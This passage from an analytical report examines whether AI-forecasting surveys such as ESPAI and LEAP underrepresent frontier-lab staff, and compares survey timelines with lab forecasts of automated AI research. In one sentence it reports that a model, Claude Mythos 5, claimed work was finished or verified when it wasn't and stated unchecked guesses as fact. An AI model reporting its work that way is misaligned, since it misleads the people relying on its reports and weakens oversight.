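| Extinction or similar because humans can't control AI | 51.4% | None: the median was already 10% |

A missing group of 10% could therefore have doubled the median on the general question, from 5% to 10%, but not on the two questions above it in the table. The general question was already close to the threshold, and its median did reach 10% in 2024. Raising it to 25% would take a much larger missing group. Across the three versions, 26% of respondents in that wave answered at least 25%, so the missing researchers would have to make up about 32% of the population and all answer 25% or more.

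Missing researchers could also lower the median. In 2023, 57.8% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of at least 5%. If every missing researcher would have given it a lower chance, the median would drop below 5% once missing researchers made up more than about 13% of the population.

AI Impacts uses the same kind of argument about people who quit the survey partway through. Even if the least worried 5% quit before the end, and the least worried 5% of those remaining skipped the second extinction question, the medians would still be 5%.

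All these limits assume that the people who answered are representative of everyone invited. Worst-case limits are informative only when the missing group is small, and in 2023, 85% of those invited didn't answer. Applying the worst case to them too would allow almost any median from zero to 100%.

### When invited lab staff also answer less often

Nonresponse bias has much the same form as coverage bias. The *Total Survey Error framework*, a chapter of an online textbook, defines nonresponse bias as the average among people who answered minus the average for the whole sample. Both problems reduce a group's share of the answers, so their effects multiply.

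In a hypothetical population of 10,000 researchers, 1,000 work at frontier labs. The list includes all of the other 9,000 but only 150 of the lab staff, in line with the rough estimate of one in seven. If 15% of each group on the list responded, about 23 lab staff and 1,350 others would answer. If lab staff instead responded at the lower rate that ESPAI found for industry researchers, about 9%, only about 14 would answer. They would make up 1% of the respondents, though lab staff are 10% of the population.

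Undercoverage causes most of that loss. If lab staff responded as often as everyone else, their share of the answers would rise only from 1.0% to 1.6%. If all 1,000 were on the list but still responded at their low rate, their share would be about 6%.

To include both problems, the formula needs s, the group's share of the population, and q, its share of the answers:

error = (s − q) × (average among others − average among lab staff)

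Here s − q is 9 percentage points. If lab staff's median date were again seven years away and the survey's date were 24 years away, the corrected date would be about two and a half years earlier than the survey's.

For example, researchers in Asia were 84% as likely as the average to respond in 2023, and respondents who had done their undergraduate degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. If researchers in Asia made up 40% of the contact list (an assumed figure), they would be about 34% of the respondents. Multiplying the missing 6 points by 11 years gives about 0.7 years, which suggests that their lower response rate made the survey's date less than a year too late. This estimate is rough because the response rate is for people working in Asia, while the difference of opinion is for people who studied there.

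### A larger effect from wording

Most of these corrections are smaller than the gap between ESPAI's two ways of asking about timing. In 2023, the forecast date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 17 years away when respondents gave years for set probabilities (the fixed-probabilities framing) and 34 years away when they gave probabilities for set years (the fixed-years framing).

The effect also appears in the raw answers about when machines could do a retail salesperson's job. Asked for the chance that this would be possible by 2043, the median respondent said 50%. But when others were asked for the year by which it would be 50% likely, about 85% named 2043 or earlier.

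A missing group with a median of seven years would have to be about 26% of all AI researchers to bring the combined HLMI date forward from 24 years to 17. The fixed-probabilities framing alone makes the same difference. A lab employee who tells an interviewer that they expect HLMI by a certain year is answering something close to the fixed-probabilities question, so the fairer ESPAI figure to compare them with is probably 17 years, not 24.

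An analyst's choices can have a large effect too. Adamczewski combined the answers about HLMI with those about full automation of labor, giving each equal weight, and took the median probability at each date instead of the mean. This moved the 50% date from 2047 to 2073 with the same respondents. He has very little confidence that the median is the better choice, and he advises against reducing the survey to one year. He instead summarizes it as a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

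*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists question wording and respondent selection among the weaknesses of expert surveys. It warns that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. If lab staff expect faster progress than other researchers, leaving them out would have the opposite effect, shifting the results toward slower progress.

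Undercoverage could still matter, however large the wording effect is, and the narrow 95% confidence band around ESPAI's average curve doesn't account for undercoverage. As Adamczewski explains, the band shows only how much the average might vary because the sample is finite.

### Whose views should the survey describe?

How much this matters depends on the target population. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology (1990) counts a poorly chosen target as a cause of coverage error and calls it "relevance error". This is the gap between the result a survey's sponsors ideally want and the result its specifications would produce if followed perfectly. A perfect survey of conference authors would still have this error if its readers wanted to know what staff at frontier labs expect.

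Lab staff who published nothing at ESPAI's six venues don't count as missing if the survey is meant to represent only recent authors there. The title of the 2023 paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, describes those authors accurately.

The correction for "all AI researchers" may be small, depending on who counts as one. Suppose frontier labs employ 7,000 people in research and engineering, of whom 1,000 are on the author lists. If there are 100,000 AI researchers worldwide, the missing 6,000 are 6% of the total, and including them would move the 50% date from 24 years away to 22.3 if their median answer were seven years. This assumes that the tens of thousands of other uninvited researchers think like the invited authors. If "all AI researchers" means only the 21,800 authors on the 2023 list plus the 6,000 missing lab staff, the missing staff are 22% of the total and the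 date moves to about 18 years away.

These calculations count every researcher equally, which may not suit the question. The 2001 guide makes a similar point about surveys of shops, which often miss mobile food carts. Carts sell so little that leaving them out barely changes the estimate of total sales, but leaving out the large stores would change it a lot. Frontier labs may employ a small share of the world's AI researchers, but a forecast of what the most advanced systems will do next depends heavily on their work.

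If the survey is meant to describe "people who build frontier systems", the author lists mostly contain the wrong people. On the same assumptions, only 1,000 of the 21,800 names (fewer than 5%) belong to lab staff, and perhaps 80 of them would have answered in 2023. The surveyor could discard everyone else's answers, but that would leave a small group chosen largely for its publications. Including the missing staff as a few percent of the survey's average wouldn't help either, because they are now the group the survey is trying to measure. If lab staff had a median of seven years, ESPAI's 24 years would be 17 years too long as an estimate of their views, though still a fair summary of what conference authors think.

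## Do lab staff answer differently from other researchers?

Researchers at frontier labs probably expect advances in AI sooner than academics do, perhaps by as much as ten years, but the evidence is thin. It is unclear whether they think an AI catastrophe is more or less likely.

The most useful evidence comes from studies that ask lab staff and other researchers the same questions, because wording has a large effect on the answers.

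### Industry and academia in the 2023 ESPAI

Grace and colleagues compared the 2023 respondents who worked in industry with those who worked in academia. Asked about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, both groups gave a median of 5%. Their answers were also close when they divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of HLMI:

| Long-run effect of HLMI | Industry median | Academia median |
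|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 12.75% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% |
| Neutral | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% |

(Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't add up to 100%.)

Industry respondents were a little more hopeful than academics but no less worried about the worst outcome. The difference in hope may be unreliable. Hardly anyone answers "12.75%", so that figure is probably the average of the two middle answers, and one more respondent could have changed it.

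The matching medians of 5% could also hide a real difference between industry and academia. Many people answer in round numbers, so both medians could be 5% even if 30% of one group and 49% of the other gave an answer of 10% or more.

A bigger problem is that "industry" includes anyone who works for a company, and most companies that employ AI researchers don't train frontier models. Everyone in the category had also published at one of the six venues in 2022, so the comparison is between company and university researchers who publish. It leaves out the engineers and scientists who don't, even though their absence from the surveys is the reason for making the comparison.

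These figures are all about how good or bad advanced AI would be. Grace and colleagues also compared respondents' predicted dates for HLMI by region of study, years in the field and citation count, and found a significant difference only by region. That is mild evidence against the idea that the most knowledgeable researchers expect HLMI sooner, but a long career or high citation count doesn't give someone access to unreleased models.

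Respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave extinction-type outcomes a median probability of 9%, compared with 5% among those who had thought little about them. Grace and colleagues point out that people may think about the subject because they already worry about it. Still, if lab staff discuss these questions more than other company researchers do, their answers may be closer to 9% than to the 5% for industry as a whole.

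### Interviews inside and outside the labs

Lab staff seem to discuss "intelligence explosions" more than other researchers do. In an intelligence explosion, each generation of AI builds a better one, faster than the last, until the process no longer needs people. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI systems that can do AI research, and whether such systems could lead to an intelligence explosion.

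Seven of the 25 worked at a frontier lab, and four more had done so previously. Nine were academics, five of them doctoral students. The rest worked at other companies or at nonprofits.

Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 took part (about 14%), close to ESPAI's response rate. They found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as "recursive self-improvement", and eight through workshops at NeurIPS and ICLR. The other ten came from participants' recommendations and from contacts made through MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. More than half of the participants were found through published research or academic workshops, much as in a survey that samples published authors, but personal contacts can also reach people who don't publish.

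The groups differed most clearly on how hard it will be to automate AI research. Most of the current lab researchers saw a fairly clear path for today's systems to get steadily better at programming and then take over more and more of the research. Academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles that would require new ideas. One doctoral student doubted that current language models could come up with an idea that changes the direction of the field, partly because even experts can't recognize such ideas in advance. Former lab staff had mixed views.

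There were exceptions on both sides. A professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student. One lab researcher disliked the idea of a sudden breakthrough and expected gradual change that outsiders could see coming.

The interviewers' list of questions didn't include one about dates, so the interviews can't show how many years apart the groups' expectations are. Someone who sees a clear path to automated AI research may still expect it to take a long time. But people who think it needs no further breakthroughs will usually expect it sooner than people who think it needs several.

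The groups were closer on risk. Of the 25 participants, 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, raised in 18 interviews, was that it would speed up all the other risks. The participants with little concern were mostly academics, but at least four of the nine academics shared the majority's view, since only five participants were outside the 20.

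This can't be converted into a probability of catastrophe. A researcher could put the risk of extinction at 1% and still think automated research would be the most likely cause.

All participants from frontier companies took these scenarios seriously and said their colleagues talked about them regularly. Several academics described a very different atmosphere. One said anyone who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

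### How far to trust the interviews

Field and colleagues didn't choose participants at random and don't claim to describe AI researchers in general. Their search terms would have found academics who had already written about self-improving AI, whether they defended or criticized the idea. Most academics haven't written about it and may well take it less seriously, so the true gap between labs and universities could be wider than the one in the interviews. But lab researchers recommended by people in an AI safety program may also be more interested in these scenarios than their colleagues are.

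The comparison also rests on only seven lab researchers and nine academics. Suppose six of the seven lab researchers and four of the nine academics saw a clear path. If affiliation made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about one time in eight.

The team's method of classifying answers adds more uncertainty. Field developed the categories alone, and no second person checked how he applied them. For the charts that compare the groups, he and his colleagues had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, read each transcript and assign the participant a position. The example prompt in their appendix includes the participant's type of employer. This is an odd choice for a study that compares employers, because it may make Claude more likely to classify a vague answer as a confident one when the participant works at a frontier lab.

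Some of the counts are also hard to reconcile. The abstract reports that 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable research systems to themselves, but the results section reports that half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected this and that six others gave a more qualified answer.

Field and colleagues mention two earlier, even smaller interview studies. In 2024, Owen interviewed eight researchers for the research institute Epoch AI, mainly about the different tasks that make up AI research and when machines might do them. Leibowich, Jurkovic and Davidson asked five researchers to imagine that AI had fully automated AI research, and then discussed what would still slow progress. Both studies focused on bottlenecks and forecasts rather than on how opinions vary between organizations.

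The direction of the difference in the 2025 interviews is believable because it appears both in what people said about the technology and in how they described their workplaces, but the size of the difference is unknown.

### A panel that sets out to include lab staff

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has far more participants and asks them for numerical answers. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, launched it in June 2025 and surveys the same people about once a month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe the design and the first three rounds in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

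The team wanted experts whom policymakers would consult, and drew up lists of computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the AI industry. In industry, it looked for contributors to frontier models and employees of AI companies that had raised a lot of money, so an engineer who had never published at a conference could be on the list. Invited experts could also recommend others.

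This reduces the undercoverage of lab staff, but nonresponse then brings back much of the problem. People on the industry list were the least likely to take part:

| Group | People on the full list | Took part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |

Murphy and colleagues later sorted participants by their current employer, which moved some computer scientists into industry. This put 76 of the 339 experts who completed at least one survey in industry, including 20 at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Nvidia is mainly a chip designer, so the number at the four frontier labs could be lower than 20.

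The team also tracked a broader category of "top AI labs", the ten organizations behind the 20 models trained with the most computing power. Their employees made up 18% of the people invited but only 8% of those who responded. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for this and other differences, which raised the labs' share to 16%, so each lab employee who responded counted roughly twice.

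The lab staff who responded to LEAP may not resemble those who ignored the invitation. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many members worry about catastrophic risks from AI, made up 14% of invitees and 28% of respondents. If the same happened within the labs, LEAP's lab staff may be more worried than their colleagues. When the team gave this group less weight across the whole panel, the overall results barely changed.

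### Small differences between kinds of experts

Murphy and colleagues found almost no differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry. They compared each pair of groups on 68 forecasts about the pace of AI, such as the share of American ride-hailing trips that self-driving cars will provide in 2030. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 were statistically significant, and about 20 would be significant by chance alone. The excess isn't clear evidence of real differences, because the comparisons overlap heavily. The same people supply all the answers, and a single question can produce several forecasts.

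Murphy and colleagues conclude that this casts doubt on the popular belief that employees of AI companies are especially optimistic about fast progress. But they acknowledge that comparisons between small groups can easily miss a difference.

How large a difference could they have missed? The team measures gaps with Cliff's δ (delta). Take one person at random from each of two groups, and call their forecasts X and Y. Then

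δ = P(X > Y) − P(X < Y)

where a higher forecast means faster progress. δ is 0 if neither group tends to expect more progress, and 1 if everyone in the first group expects more than everyone in the second. For self-driving cars in 2030, the median expert predicted 20% of trips and the median member of the public 12%, which corresponded to a δ of 0.26. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, had a median of 8%, and the δ between them and the experts was 0.37. Across all the forecasts, the δ between experts and the public averaged 0.16.

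With about 70 people in each group, chance makes δ vary by about 0.1 in either direction. If industry experts had differed from each of the other three groups by 0.16 on every forecast, about 80 of the 408 comparisons should have been significant, but only 32 were. So the gap between industry experts and other experts is probably smaller than the gap between experts and the public.

The groups can agree and still be wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* acknowledges that the median expert on the panel has substantially underestimated progress on at least one difficult coding benchmark.

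### Forecasts of what other panelists will say

Many LEAP questions are settled by outside facts, such as a benchmark score or a level of investment, but others are settled by the panel's own judgment. For a question about how fast AI will progress by 2030, for example, the team described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each one, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The team can later score these forecasts, even though the original question was vague.

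The average expert predicted that 23% of panelists would choose the rapid scenario. Murphy and colleagues originally misdescribed this as a 23% chance that the scenario would be the closest match. A forecaster who is certain that 23% of panelists will choose "rapid" and 77% will choose "moderate" thinks the rapid scenario has no chance of winning. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* thank the institute for revising both the paper and the post after critics pointed out the mistake.

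LEAP's question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) is similar. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, panelists gave the probability that more than half of LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The definition requires that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the equivalent human labor.

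In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert put the probability at 80%. If it does happen, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The year 2050 depends on the condition that the panel agrees at some point before 2100. To get an overall probability, multiply by 80%. This gives about 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the date with an even chance is in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because it combines the medians of two separate answers.)

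ESPAI's 2024 respondents gave HLMI an even chance by 2042, even though HLMI includes physical work. So LEAP, which deliberately recruited lab staff, has produced a later date than a survey of conference authors. This is weak evidence about the lab staff themselves, because they are a small minority on LEAP, which also includes many economists and policy researchers, and because the two surveys asked quite different questions.

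Questions about the panel also tend to hide disagreement between groups. Suppose a lab researcher expects AGI in 2029 but thinks that most panelists won't accept that it exists until 2035. Her correct answer is 2035. An economist who doesn't expect AGI until much later has to predict the same panel's vote, so their answers may be closer together than their views about the technology.

### The likely size of the difference

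On timelines, the interviews suggest that lab staff expect faster progress, while LEAP finds little difference between industry and everyone else. Both could be true, because only about a quarter of LEAP's industry group (20 of 76) worked at the five leading companies. If the rest have the same views as experts outside industry, the industry average would show only about a quarter of any gap between the leading companies and everyone else.

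For example, a δ of 0.3 between lab staff and other experts would be larger than the gap between experts and the public over self-driving cars, but it would appear as a δ of only 0.08 in the industry group as a whole. That would produce about 35 significant results out of 408, close to the 32 that Murphy and colleagues found. LEAP's results can't rule out such a gap, but they don't show that it exists, since chance or a small difference between, say, economists and policy researchers could also explain a few extra significant results.

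Converting δ into years requires an assumption about how much individual researchers disagree. Suppose the typical researcher outside the labs expects HLMI in 24 years, and half of these researchers give a date between 12 and 48 years away. If lab staff disagree among themselves about as much, a δ of 0.3 would mean that the typical lab researcher expects HLMI in about 14 years, ten years sooner.

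A median of seven years among lab staff would need a δ of about 0.6. Even after dilution in the industry group, a difference that large should have produced about 80 significant results. LEAP is therefore some evidence against such a gap, at least among the lab staff who joined the panel. This evidence is limited because most of LEAP's questions cover narrower topics than HLMI, and people who expect HLMI soon may not expect self-driving cars to spread any faster.

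It is unclear whether lab staff would rate the risks of AI higher or lower than other researchers do. In ESPAI, industry respondents gave slightly more weight to extremely good outcomes than academics did, but people who had thought a lot about advanced AI gave higher probabilities of extinction. Lab staff may belong to both groups.

The size of the difference is uncertain for the same reason as with timelines. If a fifth of the 18,459 people that the 2023 survey reached worked in industry, about 340 of them would have answered at the industry response rate of 9%. About 80 of those, or roughly a quarter, might have been lab staff. Suppose 60% of the lab staff and 45% of the other industry respondents gave extinction a probability of at least 10%. The median for lab staff would then be at least 10%, but just under 49% of all industry respondents would have given a probability that high, and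 the industry median would still be 5%.

The industry median would also be exactly 5% if only 40% of lab staff gave a probability of at least 5%, compared with 58% of the others, though the lab median would then be below 5%. ESPAI's result is therefore compatible with lab staff being twice as worried as academics or half as worried.

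## How do lab staff's stated timelines compare with the surveys?

The clearest dated forecast from inside a frontier lab is for 2028, about 14 years before ESPAI's latest date for HLMI and 22 years before LEAP's for AGI. But that forecast is for a narrower event. Adjusting for this leaves a gap of perhaps five to ten years with ESPAI and a larger one with LEAP.

It is much less clear whether ordinary lab staff share the forecast, because most people who publish dates are company leaders. Anthropic has polled some of its staff, but the two polls with detailed results had only 16 and 18 participants, and the questions were about the next few months.

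### Company targets and leaders' forecasts

In its post *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI gives March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a system that could design new model architectures and improve the alignment of later models (how reliably they pursue the goals their developers intend).

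A company might set a target date that it has only a one-in-three chance of meeting, because an ambitious deadline helps it direct money and people. OpenAI's target of March 2028 therefore can't be treated as the date by which its researchers think success is more likely than not.

In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in his newsletter (*Import AI 455*) that there is about a 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, a frontier model will be able to train its own successor without human help. If pressed for a figure for 2027, he would say 30%, and he doesn't expect it in 2026. A straight line between the two figures reaches 50% around the end of August 2028. He told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that the trend would, if anything, speed up.

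Clark also thinks that if this hasn't happened by the end of 2028, today's methods probably have a fundamental flaw that people will need new inventions to fix. The remaining 40% of his forecast could therefore fall long after 2028.

Forecasts like this can sound more certain when other people repeat them. Pistillo and colleagues write that frontier AI companies expect to complete the "handoff" of AI research to machines between 2027 and 2028, and they cite Clark's newsletter and OpenAI's post. But Clark was giving his own view, and he thought 2027 was unlikely. He was also predicting what a model would be able to do. A complete handoff, as Pistillo and colleagues define it, also requires companies to let AI agents make every decision, including whether to release a new model, and a company with the technology could still keep people in charge.

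Other statements do not specify a date. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (June 2026) quoted a post in which Clark argued that AI could become capable of this "in the near future". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI systems were starting to improve themselves across the industry. Google DeepMind is the most cautious of the three companies in Clark's account, since it says only that alignment research should be automated "when feasible".

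Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, said in July 2026 that AI agents had advanced less than he expected. We can't infer his timeline from this, because someone who originally expected advanced AI very early could be disappointed and still expect it soon.

### Why Clark expects it so soon

Clark relies mainly on public evidence, such as research papers, benchmark scores and released products. In one test he cites, a model has to speed up a program that trains a small language model. Claude Opus 4 made the program 2.9 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

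On a harder test, AI systems still do much worse than people. The task is to take a small language model that has had only basic training and make it better at things such as mathematics and coding. The best AI systems scored 25% to 28%, while versions of the model that researchers at AI companies prepared scored 51%.

Clark concludes that AI can already automate much, perhaps all, of AI engineering, but that it's unclear how much research it can automate. In his view, the field mostly advances when people make a system larger, see what breaks and fix it. An AI system with few original ideas could therefore still build a better successor, though more slowly. But he thinks some creativity is necessary, so he doesn't expect the milestone in 2027.

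In Field and colleagues' interviews, academics and lab researchers also disagreed about the need for new ideas. But Clark's forecast is a poor guide to what unreleased models can do, because his evidence is mostly public and an academic could have read the same papers and given the same odds.

Anthropic, which ran the speed test, reached a more cautious conclusion about the same model. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company says its recent models score so well on such tests that the results can no longer show whether a model falls short of a human researcher. It relied mainly on its staff's daily experience with the model. The official responsible for Anthropic's safety policy talked to employees, watched how they worked, and judged that the model did not seem close to being able to replace the company's research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones.

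In June 2026 Anthropic reached the same conclusion about a newer model, Claude Mythos 5. The company examined 886 everyday uses. In 41 of them, for example, the model stated an unchecked guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as finished or verified when it wasn't.

The threshold in Anthropic's policy is the ability to replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, which is close to Clark's milestone. The two assessments don't contradict each other, because models could be far from that threshold in June 2026 and still reach it by the end of 2028. But someone who read only the system cards would probably expect a longer wait than a reader of Clark's newsletter alone.

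### A joint paper with leading academics

In September 2026 Clark and 21 others published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They expect AI to automate most AI research and development within a few years, and possibly all of it.

Only three of the 22 list OpenAI or Anthropic as an affiliation. They are Clark, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anton Korinek, an economist who also works at the University of Virginia. Most of the others, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, work at universities or policy institutes. This makes the paper weak evidence about lab staff, but it does show that some prominent academics also take short timelines seriously. It can't show how many do, since people who disagreed would not have signed.

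The paper's most specific date is mid-2028, by which time some "tentative extrapolations" suggest AI will automate research projects that take a person months. The extrapolations use the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Time horizons doubled about every seven months at first and have doubled about every three months since 2024.

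The projected time horizon depends heavily on which doubling trend continues. Clark puts the time horizon at about 12 hours in early 2026. If it doubled every three months from the end of February 2026, it would reach about 7,700 hours by mid-2028, or nearly four years of full-time work. If it doubled every seven months, it would reach about 190 hours, or five weeks.

A system with a time horizon of several months would still fail at half of the projects of that length. Chan and colleagues also warn that success on benchmarks doesn't always make people more productive. Their mid-2028 date is a reasonable reading of a trend, but the 22 authors did not give individual forecasts that could be averaged.

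### What Anthropic asked its staff

Anthropic has included a section on an "internal model use survey" in some of its system cards since at least May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The best-documented of these is the early 2026 survey on Claude Opus 4.6, because METR reviewed its questions.

Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in" replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the tools around it. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), five of the 16 initially chose something other than "unlikely". Anthropic then contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It also reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold,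 but only 15 had said so, because one of the five never answered the question directly.

METR had several objections to the survey. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who saw a 40% chance of replacing junior researchers within three months, which is an extremely short timeline, would have had to choose the same answer as one who saw no chance.

The wording may also have encouraged low answers. The survey's introduction told employees that Anthropic would use it to help decide whether the model had reached a risk threshold, and the key question appeared under a heading about abilities "we don't expect to see" within three months. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR found no sign that it had put strong pressure on them, but had seen only summaries of those conversations. (Anthropic also had the right to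 veto the publication of METR's review, though it removed nothing.)

Based on its earlier experiments with software developers, METR also doubts that people can accurately judge AI's effects on their own work. If METR is right, the problem would affect any survey of lab staff, however well worded. METR did agree that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but mainly because of evidence from outside the survey.

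Anthropic asked 18 employees a similar question about Claude Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the surrounding software. Anthropic didn't discuss these answers with the participants, but suspected the numbers would fall if it did, as had happened with Opus 4.6. Participants said the model's weaknesses included managing vague, week-long tasks, understanding the organization's priorities and checking its own work.

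Judging by first answers, the number of employees who expected a replacement did not rise between the two models. It was five of 16 for Opus 4.6 and four or five of 18 for Mythos Preview, the more capable model, depending on whether the person who saw a replacement already was also one of the four. The Opus 4.6 figure fell to zero after follow-up conversations, but that zero is not comparable with the Mythos Preview figures, which did not come after such conversations.

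The samples are too small to show a trend in either direction. If the 18 were a random sample of Anthropic's research staff, the share of all research staff who thought a replacement already existed could be anywhere from under 1% to about 27%. They may not have been, which would make the uncertainty larger.

Neither poll can provide a median date, because someone who thinks a replacement is unlikely within three months could expect one next year or in 30 years. The answers are compatible with both ESPAI's forecast and Clark's, since he didn't expect his milestone in 2026 either.

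### The statements side by side

The table runs roughly from the narrowest milestone to the broadest.

| Who | When | Milestone | Date or probability | Number of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff on Opus 4.6, as reviewed by METR | Early 2026 | Replaces an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest tool improvements | 5 first chose an answer other than "unlikely"; after follow-up, 15 chose "unlikely" and 1 gave no direct answer | 16 |
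| Anthropic staff on Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Replaces an entry-level research scientist or engineer | 1 said it already could; 4 gave a 50% chance after three months of further work | 18 |
| Chan and colleagues | September 2026 | AI automates research projects that take months | Mid-2028, as a tentative extrapolation | 22 authors, 3 at OpenAI or Anthropic |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028, as a target | One company |
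| Clark | May 2026 | A frontier model can train its successor without human help | 30% by the end of 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 | 1 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AI outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 80% before 2100; if so, a median of 2050 | A panel of several hundred |
| ESPAI respondents | December 2024 | HLMI: machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 | 1,580 |
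| ESPAI respondents | December 2024 | Full automation of labor | 50% by 2098 | A subgroup of the 1,580 |

### Why the dates can't simply be subtracted

Entry-level researchers usually work on problems that someone more senior has chosen, so replacing them is easier than automating AI research as a whole. METR describes a possible stage in between, where AI does all the programming, experiments and analysis while people still set the direction. That stage could already bring much faster progress, but it wouldn't meet Clark's condition that no human is involved.

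HLMI is much broader still, since it includes physical work. Chan and colleagues give several reasons to expect AI research to be automated before most other work, and none of them applies to physical jobs such as plumbing. AI research takes place mainly on computers, and success is often easy to measure. Automating it would give a company a large advantage over its competitors, and AI companies know their own work better than anyone else's.

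Unlike HLMI, Clark's milestone has no limit on cost, so a model that spent a fortune on training its successor would still count.

LEAP's definition is closer to Clark's because it leaves out physical work, but it still covers fields such as law and accounting. LEAP also counts only commercially available systems, so a model that did all of a company's research but was used only inside the company wouldn't qualify.

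These definitions do allow one firm comparison. HLMI includes the ability to do AI research, so anyone who gives HLMI a 15% chance by a certain date should give automated AI research at least that much. ESPAI's 2042 date implies about a 15% chance of HLMI by the end of 2028, if the average forecast follows an exponential curve like the one used earlier for the 2023 wave. Clark's figure for automated AI research is 60%. ESPAI's respondents might well give that narrower event more than 15%, so some of the difference may come from the definitions.

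### How long from automated research to HLMI?

The longer HLMI would take to follow automated AI research, the smaller the 14-year gap between Clark's forecast and ESPAI's becomes. If it took two years, a 12-year gap would remain, and the forecasts would agree only if it took 14.

Chan and colleagues have a model of what might happen to AI software after full automation. It assumes that better software makes the automated workforce larger or more capable, and that this workforce then improves the software further. If A is the quality of the software, it improves at the rate

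dA/dt = c · A^(1 + λ − β)

Here c is a constant, λ measures how much extra research labor helps, and β measures how much harder new improvements become to find. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller.

The paper's central estimates are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. At these values, each doubling in software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then software is improving more than ten times as fast as at the start.

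This is far from certain. The underlying study estimated the ratio λ/β for three areas of AI research, and in two of them the 90% range extends below 1, where progress would slow down. The calculation also ignores any shortage of computing power or data. (The study measured research labor by counting people who had published papers, so it has its own version of the problem with author lists. If the number of unpublished lab researchers grew faster than the number of authors, the ratio is probably too high.)

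Better software also wouldn't produce HLMI immediately. Chan and colleagues note that even AI systems far more capable than people might have to wait for scientific experiments and for supply chains of specialized materials. Robots would have to become good and cheap enough to replace people in physical jobs. A delay of three to ten years between automated AI research and HLMI seems reasonable, though someone who expects no acceleration could defend a much longer one.

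### How much of the gap remains

Adding three to ten years to Clark's date gives HLMI between about 2031 and 2038, which leaves a gap of four to 11 years with ESPAI. (Adding a delay to a median is only approximate, because Clark's forecast has such a long tail.)

The survey's date also matters, because ESPAI's respondents answered in December 2024, 17 months before Clark published his odds. Their date for HLMI had shifted earlier by five years in the 14 months between the last two waves. If it kept shifting at that rate, it would have reached about 2036 by May 2026, and the remaining gap would be at most five years.

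A correction for wording would widen the gap again, because Clark gave probabilities for particular years, the format that produced the later dates in ESPAI's 2023 wave. These adjustments are too uncertain to add up exactly, but a remaining gap of five to ten years is plausible. The interviews and LEAP's group comparisons are also consistent with a difference of up to ten years between lab staff and other researchers.

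The gap with LEAP is harder to explain. Clark published his forecast on May 4, 2026, while the panel was answering its AGI question, so both had much the same public evidence. LEAP's definition leaves out physical work, which removes one of the main reasons for a long delay. Even if AI took three to ten years to go from automating AI research to meeting LEAP's definition, Clark's forecast would still be 12 to 19 years earlier than the panel's median of 2050. The true difference is larger, because 2050 is a conditional date.

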